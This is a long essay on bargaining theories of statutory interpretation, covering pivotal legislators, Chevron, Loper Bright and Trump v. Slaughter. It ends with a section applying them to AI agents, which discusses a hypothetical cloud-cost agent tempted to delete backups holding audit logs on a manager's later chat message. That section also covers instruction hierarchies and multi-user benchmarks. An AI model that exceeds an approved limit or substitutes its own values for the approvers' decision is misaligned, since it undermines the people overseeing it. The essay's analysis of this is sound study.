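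John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan's 1990 model includes courts and committees. The agency moves first and picks the policy it likes best among those it expects to survive. A committee that likes the agency's choice can protect it by refusing to send a bill overturning it to the floor, and a president can protect it by vetoing such a bill. The prospect of judicial review can move the agency's policy closer to what Congress wants, even if no court ever rules, because the agency would rather compromise than have a judge strike down its policy.

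William Eskridge and Ferejohn drew a constitutional argument from such models in "The Article I, Section 7 Game" (1992). The title refers to the clause that requires a bill to pass both chambers and go to the president. That requirement makes new federal law hard to create, but an agency can change policy without meeting it. Congress had tried to keep some control through the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an agency's action without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. A year later, in *Chevron*, it told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Eskridge and Ferejohn thought the two decisions together had shifted lawmaking power towards the president.

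A legislative veto, though, would have protected only part of the bargain. If the agency moved policy from 59 to 65, a majority of the 100 senators would vote to cancel the change. If it moved policy to 45, they would let the change stand. The veto protects the median member of the current chamber but not the senator at 67 whose consent was needed to pass the law.

### Whether procedures limit drift in practice

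The best direct test of deck-stacking found evidence against it. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Steven Balla studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency in charge had to publish a proposal and take comments before it settled the new fees. McNollgast's theory implies that this process should have helped the doctors whom Congress meant to benefit, but Balla found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall.

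The result makes sense because anyone may comment, and people facing a loss have more reason to. It concerns one agency and one reform, and Balla did not conclude that Congress had little influence, since Congress may have used other means. But the result shows that a procedure open to everyone can help the losers of the original fight regain some of what they lost.

In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is poorly organised to provide it. But Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) found that when more committees share responsibility for an agency, Congress has less influence over it compared with the president. When members of a coalition each want their own committee to oversee an agency, every added committee protects one member's interest but makes it harder for Congress to give the agency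 a single clear instruction.

These two studies measure the influence of the Congress then in office, so they provide little evidence on whether agencies keep to the bargain an earlier Congress made. Balla's study comes closer to testing this, because he asked whether the law's intended beneficiaries got what they wanted. Moe, in *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), complained that research on political control had focused so much on technical questions that it neglected fundamental features of bureaucracy.

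Procedures don't stop an agency from changing its interpretation of a law. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, recalls that the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it had authority over tobacco, and then claimed it under the same statute. He also cites the Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted less power than it had and insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court rejected the first agency's position in 2000 and the second's in 2007. An agency can therefore drift by doing too little as well as too much, and courts may be a more effective check on it than Congress.

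### After Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen objected to a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The statute was unclear about who should pay. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when its text is ambiguous. They may treat an agency's view as useful evidence, particularly if the agency formed it when the law was new and has kept it since. But when a statute gives an agency discretion, judges should respect that and check only that the agency has stayed within its limits.

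Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another, which gave current officials more control over its meaning. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it, which at least in principle favours the enacting Congress. The Court's preference for early and consistent agency readings also fits this view, since officials who worked with the enacting Congress are more likely to know what its members had agreed.

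In practice, the judge chooses the reading. A textualist judge may never ask what the pivotal legislators obtained. If her reading puts policy at 45, the senators can't correct it, just as they couldn't correct the agency's. McCubbins and colleagues thought that procedures would restrain the Supreme Court less than they restrain agencies, because no higher court reviews its work. *Loper Bright* therefore takes power from current agency officials and gives much of it to current judges. The main difference is that judges serve for life and follow precedent, so their reading is less likely to change after an election.

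### The president's power to dismiss commissioners

McCubbins and colleagues had also noticed that the president has an advantage once a law is in force, because he can fire the heads of most agencies and give them orders without anyone's agreement. They expected Congress to keep looking for ways to protect its bargains from him. One way was to give power to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress went on to create many more such agencies, assuming they would be partly independent of the White House.

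In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not give the kind of cause the statute required, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the Constitution gives this power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove at will the officials who use it. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the removal protections for Federal Reserve governors.

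Slaughter argued that Congress relied on the old rule when it created independent agencies. Roberts answered, in terms close to the congressional dominance hypothesis, that freeing an agency from the president often results only in "increased subservience to congressional direction". The FTC study gives his claim some support. But the subcommittee in that study was not the coalition that wrote the commission's laws, and moving control from a subcommittee to the president doesn't return it to that coalition.

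Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. If Congress granted the power and the independence as a single bargain, a court that removes only the independence enforces just part of that bargain, as it would by striking down one title of an omnibus bill. The majority noted that it usually removes the invalid clause and keeps the rest of the statute, though nobody had asked it to decide whether to do so here.

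Congress will find it hard to take the power back from the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports Justice Gorsuch's view that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto, because a president is unlikely to sign away his own authority.

The example shows how much could depend on who interprets a law enacted at 59. Suppose its wording is vague enough to allow any of the policies below, and a president at 20 later replaces the one at 80 while the senators stay the same. The new president's vetoes would protect any policy from 34 to 60.

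| Who decides what the law means | Policy under the president at 80 | Policy under the president at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who enforces the original bargain | 59 | 59 |
| An independent commission whose members want 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A judge whose own best reading is 45 | 45 | 45 |
| An agency that follows the president, with courts that defer to it | 67 | 34 |

Each president has the agency move policy as far in his direction as it can without provoking a new law. *Slaughter* moves more agencies into the last row, but *Loper Bright* removes the deference that the row assumes. Under the two decisions, judges decide what a statute's words mean, and the president controls whatever discretion the words leave. That discretion is large for the FTC, which has to decide which business practices are "unfair or deceptive". A president can also have an agency drop cases or stop collecting information,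 and courts seldom review such choices.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has already changed course. Trump dismissed two of its Democratic members before their terms ended, and it now has two Republicans and one Democrat. One of the dismissed members, Jocelyn Samuels, argued in court that Congress had staggered the members' terms to insulate them from political pressure. She dropped her case a week after *Slaughter*. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit* that the commission plans to stop collecting yearly data on the race and sex of large companies' workers. It also plans to withdraw 1980 guidelines that warn employers against requiring workers to speak only English.

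These changes reflect the preferences of today's officials, but they don't necessarily depart from the bargain of 1964. An earlier commission wrote the guidelines without needing any senator's agreement. The conservative Republicans whose votes ended the filibuster might have preferred some of the new policies to the old ones. To call the changes drift, a critic would have to show what those senators and their partners agreed to on each question, and they may not have reached any agreement on many of them.

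Congress can still use the methods that McNollgast described. The Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must make decisions. Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it can act, which would let the Senate block the commission by refusing to confirm new members. It could also require more than a simple majority for important decisions, so that at least one member of the other party had to agree. This would give the minority party a veto gate inside the agency and slow the agency down whichever party held the presidency. But a president could veto the bill that created the rule.

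## Whether pivotal legislators' views should have legal authority

A judge can accept that pivotal legislators' statements are good evidence of what a coalition agreed to without accepting that a court must follow that agreement when the text is unclear, and vice versa. She might be sure what Congress agreed to in 1964 and still think that a court today should follow an agency or current public values. Or she might think that courts must follow such agreements but that the record is too unreliable to show what they were.

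A court can go further and treat a statement almost as if Congress had enacted it. Manning (2014), in *Chevron and Legislative History*, gives the example of *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989), which he thinks may have been the high point of the Supreme Court's reliance on such statements. A statute let people who won certain civil rights suits recover "a reasonable attorney's fee". Committee reports in both chambers cited an appeals court decision that listed twelve factors for setting a fee and also suggested that the fee should not exceed what the client's contract with the lawyer allowed. The Senate report added that three trial courts had applied the factors correctly. The Supreme Court read those three rulings, found that none treated the contract as a cap, and refused to impose one. Few senators can have known what the three rulings said about fee contracts, so the report was weak evidence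 of what the Senate understood.

### The case for enforcing the bargain

Suppose every member of Congress understood a clause to mean X, but a judge using textualist methods concludes that most readers would take it to mean Y. Seidenfeld, in *Textualism's Theoretical Bankruptcy and Its Implication for Statutory Interpretation*, argues that a judge who chooses Y substitutes her own law for the one Congress thought it was making. Because the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, he thinks courts must follow congressional intent when compelling evidence proves it.

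He uses "intent" to mean how legislators understood the words, not what they wished for. According to a familiar but disputed account, southern Democrats added the ban on sex discrimination to Title VII hoping to defeat the bill, and most members would have preferred the bill without it. Even if that account is right, the Act bans sex discrimination because that is what the legislators who voted on it understood its words to mean.

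Seidenfeld's argument is strongest when legislators shared an understanding and there is good proof of it. Statements by pivotal legislators will often not meet these conditions. In McNollgast's example, a floor manager who was right nine times out of ten raised the probability that his reading was correct to only 0.69.

When members understood a bill's words differently, a judge needs a reason to prefer the pivotal legislators' understanding. The best reason is that the bill could not have passed without them. Rodriguez and Weingast (2007) developed this point in *The Paradox of Expansionist Statutory Interpretations*, using a model that Droske (2008) describes in *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction*. In the model, seven legislators are ordered from left to right, and a bill needs five votes to overcome a filibuster. If we add numbers, their ideal points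 could be 1 through 7, with the status quo at 6.5 and the bill at 4.

Legislators 1 to 5 prefer the bill to the status quo, so it passes. If they had expected a court to read the bill as 3, legislator 5 would have voted no, because 3 is 2 places from her ideal point and the status quo is 1.5 away. The other four would have accepted either reading. So only the reading at 4 had enough support to become law.

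This argument limits how a court may read a statute but doesn't always identify a single reading. Legislator 5 would have accepted anything between 3.5 and 6.5, so her consent rules out a reading of 3 but doesn't help a judge choose between 4 and 5.

### Whether broad readings discouraged moderates

Rodriguez and Weingast also argue that courts make new laws harder to pass when they ignore such limits. If moderates expect judges to move a law from 4 to 3, they will vote as if it were already at 3, so more bills will fail. Legislator 5 will also vote with her own party more often, which makes Congress more polarised. Interest groups that win broad readings in court therefore make it harder for their allies in Congress to pass other laws.

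*Treaty-Making and Adjudication* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, reproduces an early abstract in which the two authors use this argument to explain why so little progressive social legislation has passed since the early 1970s. The post speculates that the same might be true of trade treaties, in which case judges who keep to the text would help diplomats reach new agreements.

The argument depends on moderates being unable to allow for what courts will do. If judges always moved laws one place to the left, supporters could write the bill at 5, judges would move it to 4, and legislator 5 would vote yes. Unpredictable courts are harder to allow for. Suppose judges are equally likely to leave a law alone or to move it four places to the left. However supporters word the bill, the result will then be on average at least two places from legislator 5's ideal point, so she will prefer the status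 quo. An erratic court may therefore do more damage to legislative bargaining than a consistently liberal one.

The historical evidence is weaker than the model. Rodriguez and Weingast rely on *Calvert Cliffs* and on civil rights cases such as *Weber*. In their account, as Droske reports it, supporters of the National Environmental Policy Act had to assure moderates that agencies could keep existing procedures that served other environmental laws, and Judge Wright's ruling in *Calvert Cliffs* undid this compromise. But Weingast, writing with McCubbins and Noll, had earlier praised the same ruling as faithful to the bargain between Muskie and Jackson. *Weber* was decided in 1979, several years after the slowdown they want to explain began.

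Congress also codified Judge Pratt's clean-air rule in 1977 and disparate impact in 1991. Some moderates were evidently still willing to legislate on subjects where courts had gone further than Congress. Others may have responded by demanding more exact wording, which would fit the hundreds of pages of specific rules in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Droske writes that Rodriguez and Weingast "surmise" that moderates changed their votes because of the courts. A senator's statement that he or she refused to support a bill for this reason would be better evidence.

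Slocum accepts Rodriguez and Weingast's main thesis but argues that judges now make a different mistake. He writes that the dominant trend for some time has been to rely on rules of interpretation that typically narrow a statute. He grants that narrow readings may not discourage moderates, but objects that they are inconsistent with the courts' role as faithful agents of Congress. In the example, a court that read the bill at 4 as 5 would please legislator 5 but take away part of what the other four had won. If those four expected a reading close to 6.5, they would have little reason to spend time on the bill. A court that enforces bargains has to avoid reading statutes either too broadly or too narrowly, even though Rodriguez and Weingast's argument about incentives mainly concerns broad readings.

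### Following today's legislature instead

Einer Elhauge, a law professor, also wants to satisfy the legislators who passed a law, but he would have judges resolve unclear wording by asking what today's Congress and president would enact. He argues that the original legislators would have preferred this rule. It gives them influence over every unclear statute while they are in office, which he thinks they value more than permanent control over the few statutes they passed.

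His rule applies only to unclear text, and only when Congress is unlikely to act or would act slowly. The preference must be one that could get through both chambers and past the president. An official act, such as an agency's interpretation or a recent law on the subject, must show what that preference is. Congress can also opt out of the rule.

Droske doubts that the rule would protect moderates. Agencies answer mainly to the president and to oversight committees, so an agency's interpretation may not be able to survive a filibuster. This problem has grown since *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president more control over commissions. A recent law is better evidence, but it may contain provisions that could not have passed on their own. Unclear wording is also often where supporters and moderates compromised, so they may care a great deal about it.

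Elhauge's claim about what legislators would prefer depends on how much each law matters to them. A senator who values the limit she won in one law at 30, and influence over each of 20 older laws at 1, would rather keep her limit. Elhauge thinks that even the Congresses that passed the civil rights laws of the 1960s would have chosen his rule. But the supporters of the 1964 Act had seen the Senate refuse cloture on civil rights bills eleven times, and they may well have cared more about securing that one law than about influencing many others.

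### Congress enacts only text

The main constitutional objection to following pivotal legislators is that both chambers and the president approve a text, but nobody votes on a floor manager's explanation of it. This is a good reason not to treat the explanation as law, but a weaker reason not to use it to understand the text. John Manning, the leading academic defender of textualism, concedes in a passage Selby quotes in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?* that the procedure for passing laws shows which texts are law but does not by itself show how judges should interpret them.

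In *Textualism as a Nondelegation Doctrine*, Manning (1997) objected to judges' reliance on committee reports. Once members of Congress know that judges rely on these reports, they can leave a question out of the bill and answer it in the report. Part of Congress then decides something that the Constitution reserves for both chambers and the president. The same objection applies to giving the pivots' views legal authority, because the pivots are also only part of Congress.

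Strauss, in *The Courts and the Congress*, agrees that courts should not give legal authority to individual items in the record. But he thinks judges should know a law's political history and let it persuade them. He argues that Congress has not formally delegated anything, because the judge still decides and the history can only influence her. He fears that judges who ignore this history will find it easier to follow their own politics, as he thinks American judges did when they resisted the labour laws of the Progressive Era.

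He also finds the refusal artificial. On one day in December 1997, Justice Anthony Kennedy explained a conspiracy law partly by quoting the drafters of a model criminal code, and declined to join a paragraph in another opinion that quoted the sponsor of an election law.

Strauss's defence supports McNollgast less than it might seem to. He wants judges to know what problem concerned Congress and the general direction of its response. He does not claim that "bits and pieces" of reports or debates can settle a particular question, and a floor manager's answer to one senator is such a piece.

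If a court treats the manager's answer only as evidence, the manager no longer makes law for the rest of Congress. But members still have a reason to make misleading statements whenever a judge might believe them. McNollgast's distinction between cheap talk and costly signals addresses that problem but doesn't remove it.

Another of Manning's arguments applies even when legislators describe their intent honestly. Suppose Congress tells the National Park Service to ban "disruptive pets" from parks, and a committee report explains that the term covers cats but not dogs. A court that enforced the report would take away a choice that the text gives to the Park Service, even though the report seems only to clarify the law. Manning concluded that judges should not use legislative history in this way in *Chevron* cases. His point still applies after *Loper Bright* to statutes that give an agency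 discretion.

### Compromises that nobody recorded

Textualists also claim to protect compromise. According to Manning, the Constitution lets political minorities demand compromise as "the price of assent", and exact wording most reliably secures what they obtained. A judge who tidies up an odd clause might unknowingly undo a deal. Selby accepts that courts should respect a compromise that appears in the text or the record, but he objects to presuming that an odd clause resulted from one.

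His leading example is *Barnhart v. Sigmon Coal* (2002), about a law that made companies pay for retired miners' health benefits. A company that took over a business related to a coal operator had to contribute. The law had no matching rule for a company that took over the operator itself, even though that company was more closely connected to the miners. Six justices refused to add one because the omission might have been part of a deal. They had evidence that the law as a whole had been hard fought, but no evidence of a deal on this point.

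Justice Scalia came closer to the language of pivotal legislators in his dissent in *Abramski v. United States* (2014). The majority held that a man had committed a crime under federal gun law by falsely declaring that he was the actual buyer of a gun he bought for his uncle. Scalia suggested that "those whose votes were needed" for the law might have wanted to let a lawful buyer use an agent. McNollgast would ask which members these were and what they did to limit the law in this way.

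Selby gives several reasons for not protecting hidden deals:

- Citizens can't judge their representatives by bargains they don't know about. He finds a preference for openness in the Constitution, which lets one-fifth of the members present in either chamber force a recorded vote.
- Legislators who want an odd result can write it plainly. The coal law could have stated that an operator's successors did not have to pay.
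- Other members might have voted against the bill if they had known about the deal.

The last reason is a problem for the argument from consent. If supporters privately promise legislator 5 a narrow reading, the bill still needs the votes of four other members, who have not agreed to the promise. An exchange on the floor before the vote is different, because the others can object or withdraw their support.

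Selby's criticism therefore does little to weaken the argument of McNollgast, who rely on the public record. But a court's use of even a public exchange can surprise the people who have to obey the law, since few of them read the Congressional Record. The surprise is most serious in a criminal case like *Abramski*, and it is the same whether the court calls the exchange binding or persuasive. Seidenfeld denies that public notice can justify textualism as a general theory, but a judge could still reasonably refuse to let a floor exchange make a criminal law harsher.

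### Rewarding members who hold out

Giving pivots' views legal authority would also encourage legislators to feign reluctance. Consider legislator 4 in the seven-member example, who likes the bill. If judges gave special weight to hesitant members, she could pretend to have doubts, ask for assurances on the floor and then vote yes. Other members would do the same, and the record would become less useful for identifying the real pivot.

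The method could also add to inequalities in representation. Each state has two senators whatever its population, and Selby cites a count from 2015 in which the Senate's 46 Democrats had received 20 million more votes than its 54 Republicans. He argues that the Constitution already gives political minorities great power to block legislation, and asks why courts should give them more power when interpreting it. He is criticising the textualists' presumption, but his question also applies to McNollgast.

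Supporters of the bargaining approach can answer that enforcing a concession gives a minority no new power. It only stops courts from taking back what the minority won with the power it had. This answer is convincing for changes to the text, such as the 1964 removal of the employment commission's power to sue. It doesn't justify giving special weight to a pivotal senator's opinion about a clause she never tried to change. If her opinion counts only as evidence, she gains less by holding out, but she still gains whenever it persuades a judge.

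### Whether judges could apply it

Adrian Vermeule, another law professor, rejects attempts to prove that an interpretive method is constitutionally required or illegitimate, according to Siegel's (2007) review of his book *Judging under Uncertainty*. Vermeule is more concerned with how well ordinary judges, with limited time and knowledge, would carry out each method.

Finding a pivot takes a lot of time and expertise. A federal appeals judge who spends 2,000 hours a year on 300 appeals has less than seven hours for each. Rodriguez and Weingast's article on the Civil Rights Act is 125 pages long, and they published it 24 years after *Weber*. Weingast's two accounts of *Calvert Cliffs* suggest that even an expert can reach opposite conclusions about who agreed to what.

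In *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, Vermeule (2003) applies Shepsle's phrase about Congress to the courts. Judges don't act as one body either, which weakens the argument that enforcing bargains would encourage moderates to compromise. A senator can rely on a concession only if she expects most judges to honour it. If only one judge adopts McNollgast's canons, that judge does extra work and the senator is hardly any safer.

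This objection is just as strong if pivotal legislators' views count only as evidence, since the judge still must identify those legislators and decide whom to believe. She can limit the risk by using the method only when the record is short and clear, as it was for the words "detailed statement" in the environmental policy act.

### What courts have done

Courts paid attention to influential legislators long before McNollgast wrote. Manning says the Supreme Court once gave weight to the views of "pivotal legislators", but he means sponsors and committee members, whom other members were supposed to look to for guidance. Many of these sponsors and committee members were ardent supporters whose votes were never in doubt.

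The Supreme Court does not seem to have adopted McNollgast's approach, though it has sometimes enforced a compromise it found in the record. Selby discusses three examples.

| Case | Compromise | What the Court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Block v. North Dakota* (1983) | Congress and the executive branch settled on a twelve-year limit for suits claiming land from the federal government | Refused to let a state avoid the limit |
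| *Stewart v. Abend* (1990) | Authors, publishers and film studios negotiated the terms of a copyright law | Kept closely to the wording and refused to infer a broader policy from it |
| *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010) | Congress dropped a proposal to let regulators challenge investment advisers' fees as unreasonable, after the industry objected | Discouraged judges from second-guessing fees that a fund's board had approved on good information |

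*Block* is the closest to McNollgast's approach, because the president could have vetoed a bill that the executive branch opposed. The Court even set aside a canon that would normally have exempted the state from the time limit. But it did not try in any of the three cases to work out whose votes the bill needed or who would have been penalized for lying. The bargainers in *Stewart* were private interests with no vote in Congress.

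In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Court refused to infer a compromise from an odd phrase. The Affordable Care Act offered subsidies for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State", and its challengers argued that this excluded federally run exchanges. An appeals court had agreed, partly because courts must respect legislative compromises. Six justices rejected that reading because it would have undermined the insurance markets that Congress was trying to improve. They could also have used the pivots' silence as evidence. Any senator who had made such a large exclusion a condition of her vote would have had good reason to mention it before the vote, and nobody could find a member of Congress who had intended it.

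## Whether an AI should give more weight to those who approved an instruction

Companies also make decisions that need several people's consent, and some now give the resulting instructions to AI agents. These are programs built on large language models that can take actions such as deleting files. When an instruction is unclear, the agent has to interpret it, much as a judge interprets a statute. If the instruction needed certain people's approval, the agent could give extra weight to their understanding of it, as McNollgast would have judges do for pivotal legislators.

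Researchers have written less about this question than about using legal interpretation as a guide for AI or testing models on conflicting instructions from several people. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) connects the use of legal interpretation in AI to positive political theory and credits McCubbins and Weingast with some of the first formal models of interpretation. But it doesn't discuss whether the people who had to approve an instruction should have a special say in what it means, and the experiments described below don't test this. The argument about approvers is therefore an analogy with the debate over statutes, and its example is invented.

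### An order to cut cloud spending

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for cloud computing. A manager writes a plan that tells an AI agent to cut this bill by 20%. Company rules require both finance and security to approve the plan. Finance approves it at once, but security refuses until the manager adds the sentence "Do not delete audit records". These records show who did what on the company's systems.

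The agent saves $14,000 a month by shutting down idle servers. Deleting old backups would save another $8,000 a month, bringing the total saving to 22%. Some of the backups contain old logs. The manager then writes in a chat message that backups aren't audit records and that the agent should delete them.

In McNollgast's terms, the manager is the ardent supporter, security is the pivot, and the added sentence is the concession that won security's consent. Finance also had to approve, but it changed nothing, so its approval shows only that it preferred the plan to no plan. The chat message resembles a remark that a member of Congress inserts in the record after the vote, because it came too late for security to consider before approving the plan. An answer about old backups that the manager gave security before it signed would be much better evidence.

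| Position in the debate over statutes | What it would advise the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Textualists | Find out what "audit records" ordinarily means in the company, starting with its written policies |
| Purposivists | Keep any backup that serves the purpose of the clause, such as letting an auditor trace past events |
| McNollgast | Look for what security and the manager told each other before the approval, and ignore the chat message |
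| Nourse | Start from the edit that added the clause, and set aside any savings estimate written for the earlier draft |
| Jorgensen and Shepsle | Consider whether the two sides ever agreed about backups, and don't invent a bargain if they didn't |
| Elhauge | Ask what the people now in charge would approve |

Rodriguez and Weingast's argument again has two versions. If the agent only has to respect what security changed, it must give the clause its full effect. If it has to adopt security's point of view, it might also keep some idle servers running because security likes spare capacity, even though security never made that a condition. The first version suits a company better, since nobody asked security to redesign the plan.

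### How a company differs from a legislature

McNollgast's method estimates what absent people agreed to, so it matters much less when those people are available. The judges in *Weber* could not ask the senators of 1964, as a body, what they had agreed to about voluntary racial preferences, but the agent can message security and may have an answer the same day.

Asking also costs little compared with a serious mistake. Suppose security takes two days to reply, keeping the backups for that time costs about $530, and wrongly deleting them would cost $500,000 in fines and lost evidence. If security's answer is reliable, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance that the backups count as audit records is above about 0.1%. If a mistake would cost only $1,000 because staff could easily rebuild the files, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 53%.

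A security team's authority also has a different source from a senator's. Senators can trade their votes for almost anything, such as the benefits that Lisa Murkowski won for Alaska. A company gives its security team a veto to protect its records and systems, not to help the head of security bargain for a larger budget. If the team had used its veto to demand a condition that saved an expensive program its staff liked, the agent should still obey the condition's wording, because it is part of the approved plan. But the agent would have little reason to read it generously.

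An approver's authority may therefore cover only part of the task. Security's view of what counts as an audit record should outweigh the manager's, even if the manager is more senior, but the manager should decide which idle servers to shut down. His chat message therefore has authority on that decision, and if he had written that the agent should spare some test servers, the agent should have obeyed.

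Approvers in a company can also revise their decisions more easily than legislators, who must take a bill through every veto gate. If security decides that the backups can be deleted, it can say so in one message. McNollgast want courts to protect an old coalition's bargain from the current Congress, but a company normally wants its agents to follow its current head of security, even if a predecessor approved the plan.

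When the record doesn't address a question and nobody replies, an agent might guess what the approvers would have wanted. This would probably favour powerful people, because an executive's wishes appear in many documents while a junior reviewer may have left a single comment. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power. They recommend basing authority on explicit policies that others can check, such as who owns a resource or who has delegated a decision.

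### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency, which covers agents who act on behalf of principals, offers another way to think about the manager's message. An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what her principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of the principal's own conduct, that someone may act for the principal. The principal generally has to accept the consequences of that person's actions.

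The principal here is the company. A human employee who knew about the clause could not reasonably conclude from the manager's message alone that the company wanted her to delete audit records. But if she sent a deletion order from the company's account, the cloud provider could probably treat it as valid. Likewise, an AI agent's technical ability to delete a file doesn't show that it has permission.

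Apparent authority also has to come from something the principal did. The manager can't gain power over audit records by claiming to have it, and his statement that "security is fine with this" is not security's consent. The agent should look for that consent in a message from security or in the company's approval system. Courts developed these rules for people and organisations, but a company could reasonably build the same distinctions into its instructions to an AI.

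### Developers' rules on whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out a chain of command for the instructions a model should obey. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who built the application, the user's requests, and finally default guidelines. A higher level overrides a lower one, and at the same level a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the chain of command in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

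Under these rules, the force of security's clause depends on how it reaches the agent:

- *In the developer's message.* The clause outranks anything the manager writes later as a user.
- *In the manager's own first message.* His later message is at the same level, so it can replace the clause.
- *In an approval system that the agent reads through a tool.* The clause has no authority by default. A higher-level instruction can give it some, and since October 2025 the rules have let models treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits the user's intent.

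Security gave the same approval in each case. A company that wants approvals to bind its agents should therefore put the approved conditions in the developer's message, or tell the agent in that message to follow the approval system.

Other parts of the Model Spec would make the agent more cautious even in the second case. The agent should consider the intent behind an instruction, including the likely preferences of other people with a stake in it. If the instruction may be a mistake, the agent should ask before doing anything that could cause significant harm. It should also prefer steps it can undo, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a user wants old promotional emails deleted and the assistant offers to archive them instead. But the rules also let "the original user or developer" widen the limits on what an agent may do, and in the cloud example the original user is the manager.

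According to The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. The manager and the finance and security staff could all be end users of the same product, so these categories alone don't determine whose view of the backups should prevail.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026, intended to guide model development from 2027, aims to keep humans in meaningful control of advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that models would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. On that principle, the agent should miss the 20% target if the only way to reach it is to break security's clause. The principle doesn't help the agent decide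 whether deleting backups would break the clause, and keeping humans in control doesn't fully tell it what to do when two people with different responsibilities disagree.

### Legal interpretation as a guide for AI

He et al. studied Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write general principles and a model judges which responses follow them. They point out that legislatures leave a record that can help clarify unclear words, but developers who write these principles leave no comparable record. Companies are more likely to have one, because an approval system may store each draft and comment.

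Researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier Claude constitution and asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then tested the five rules that caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations, giving every model the same interpretive strategy each time. The twelve strategies included a narrow reading, modelled on textualism, and a broad one, modelled on purposivism. The models disagreed most, or close to it, when they received no strategy.

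Without guidance, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings. That would not settle the cloud example, because a broad reading of "audit records" protects the backups, while a broad reading of the order to save money favours deleting them. The study also required every strategy to rely on the text of the rule, so the results don't show how well a model would use a record of who had agreed to what.

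In a second experiment, they had a model reword rules so that different strategies would lead to the same judgment. One rule required the model to "respect" people's privacy and several other rights, and the revised rule required it not to "infringe" them. On a scale where 0 means full agreement and 1 means an even split, average disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

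But He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author intended. If an AI reworded security's clause as "Do not delete files labelled as audit records", every model might agree on what it meant, but the clause would no longer protect the unlabelled logs in the backups. A company should therefore ask security to approve the new wording as well.

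Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models more directly with judges. A judge finds patterns in past cases and extends them to a new one, and a model does something similar with its training data. When several answers fit the past cases, the judge chooses among them by considering values such as justice or good policy. Caputo draws on the legal theorists Ronald Dworkin, who emphasised principles, and Cass Sunstein, who emphasised reasoning by analogy.

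Past cases would help the agent in the cloud example. If the security team had treated backups with old logs as audit records in three earlier clean-ups, the team would probably do so again. Choosing by general values is riskier, because the agent might replace the company's decision about its records with a view of good record-keeping that nobody there had approved.

### Experiments with several people giving instructions

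Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicting requests from invented employees, each with a job title and an authority level from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to developing new models while an engineer asks to continue. The model had to list the instructions it would accept. The correct answer put company interests and security requirements above personal requests, and otherwise favoured the person with more authority.

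The score penalises both accepting an invalid instruction and refusing a valid one. For example, a model that accepts four of five valid instructions and one invalid one scores 80 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. The models were also worse at carrying out the instructions they should have followed when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them correctly 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

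These scores are an encouraging sign that the best models can follow a known ranking, but a single ranking of people doesn't fit the cloud example, where security should prevail on records and the manager on servers. Yang and colleagues say that their fixed hierarchy is not a recommendation. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, compared with fewer than five in most earlier work. A company could use such levels to rank individual instructions instead of people, but it would still have to assign each instruction a level.

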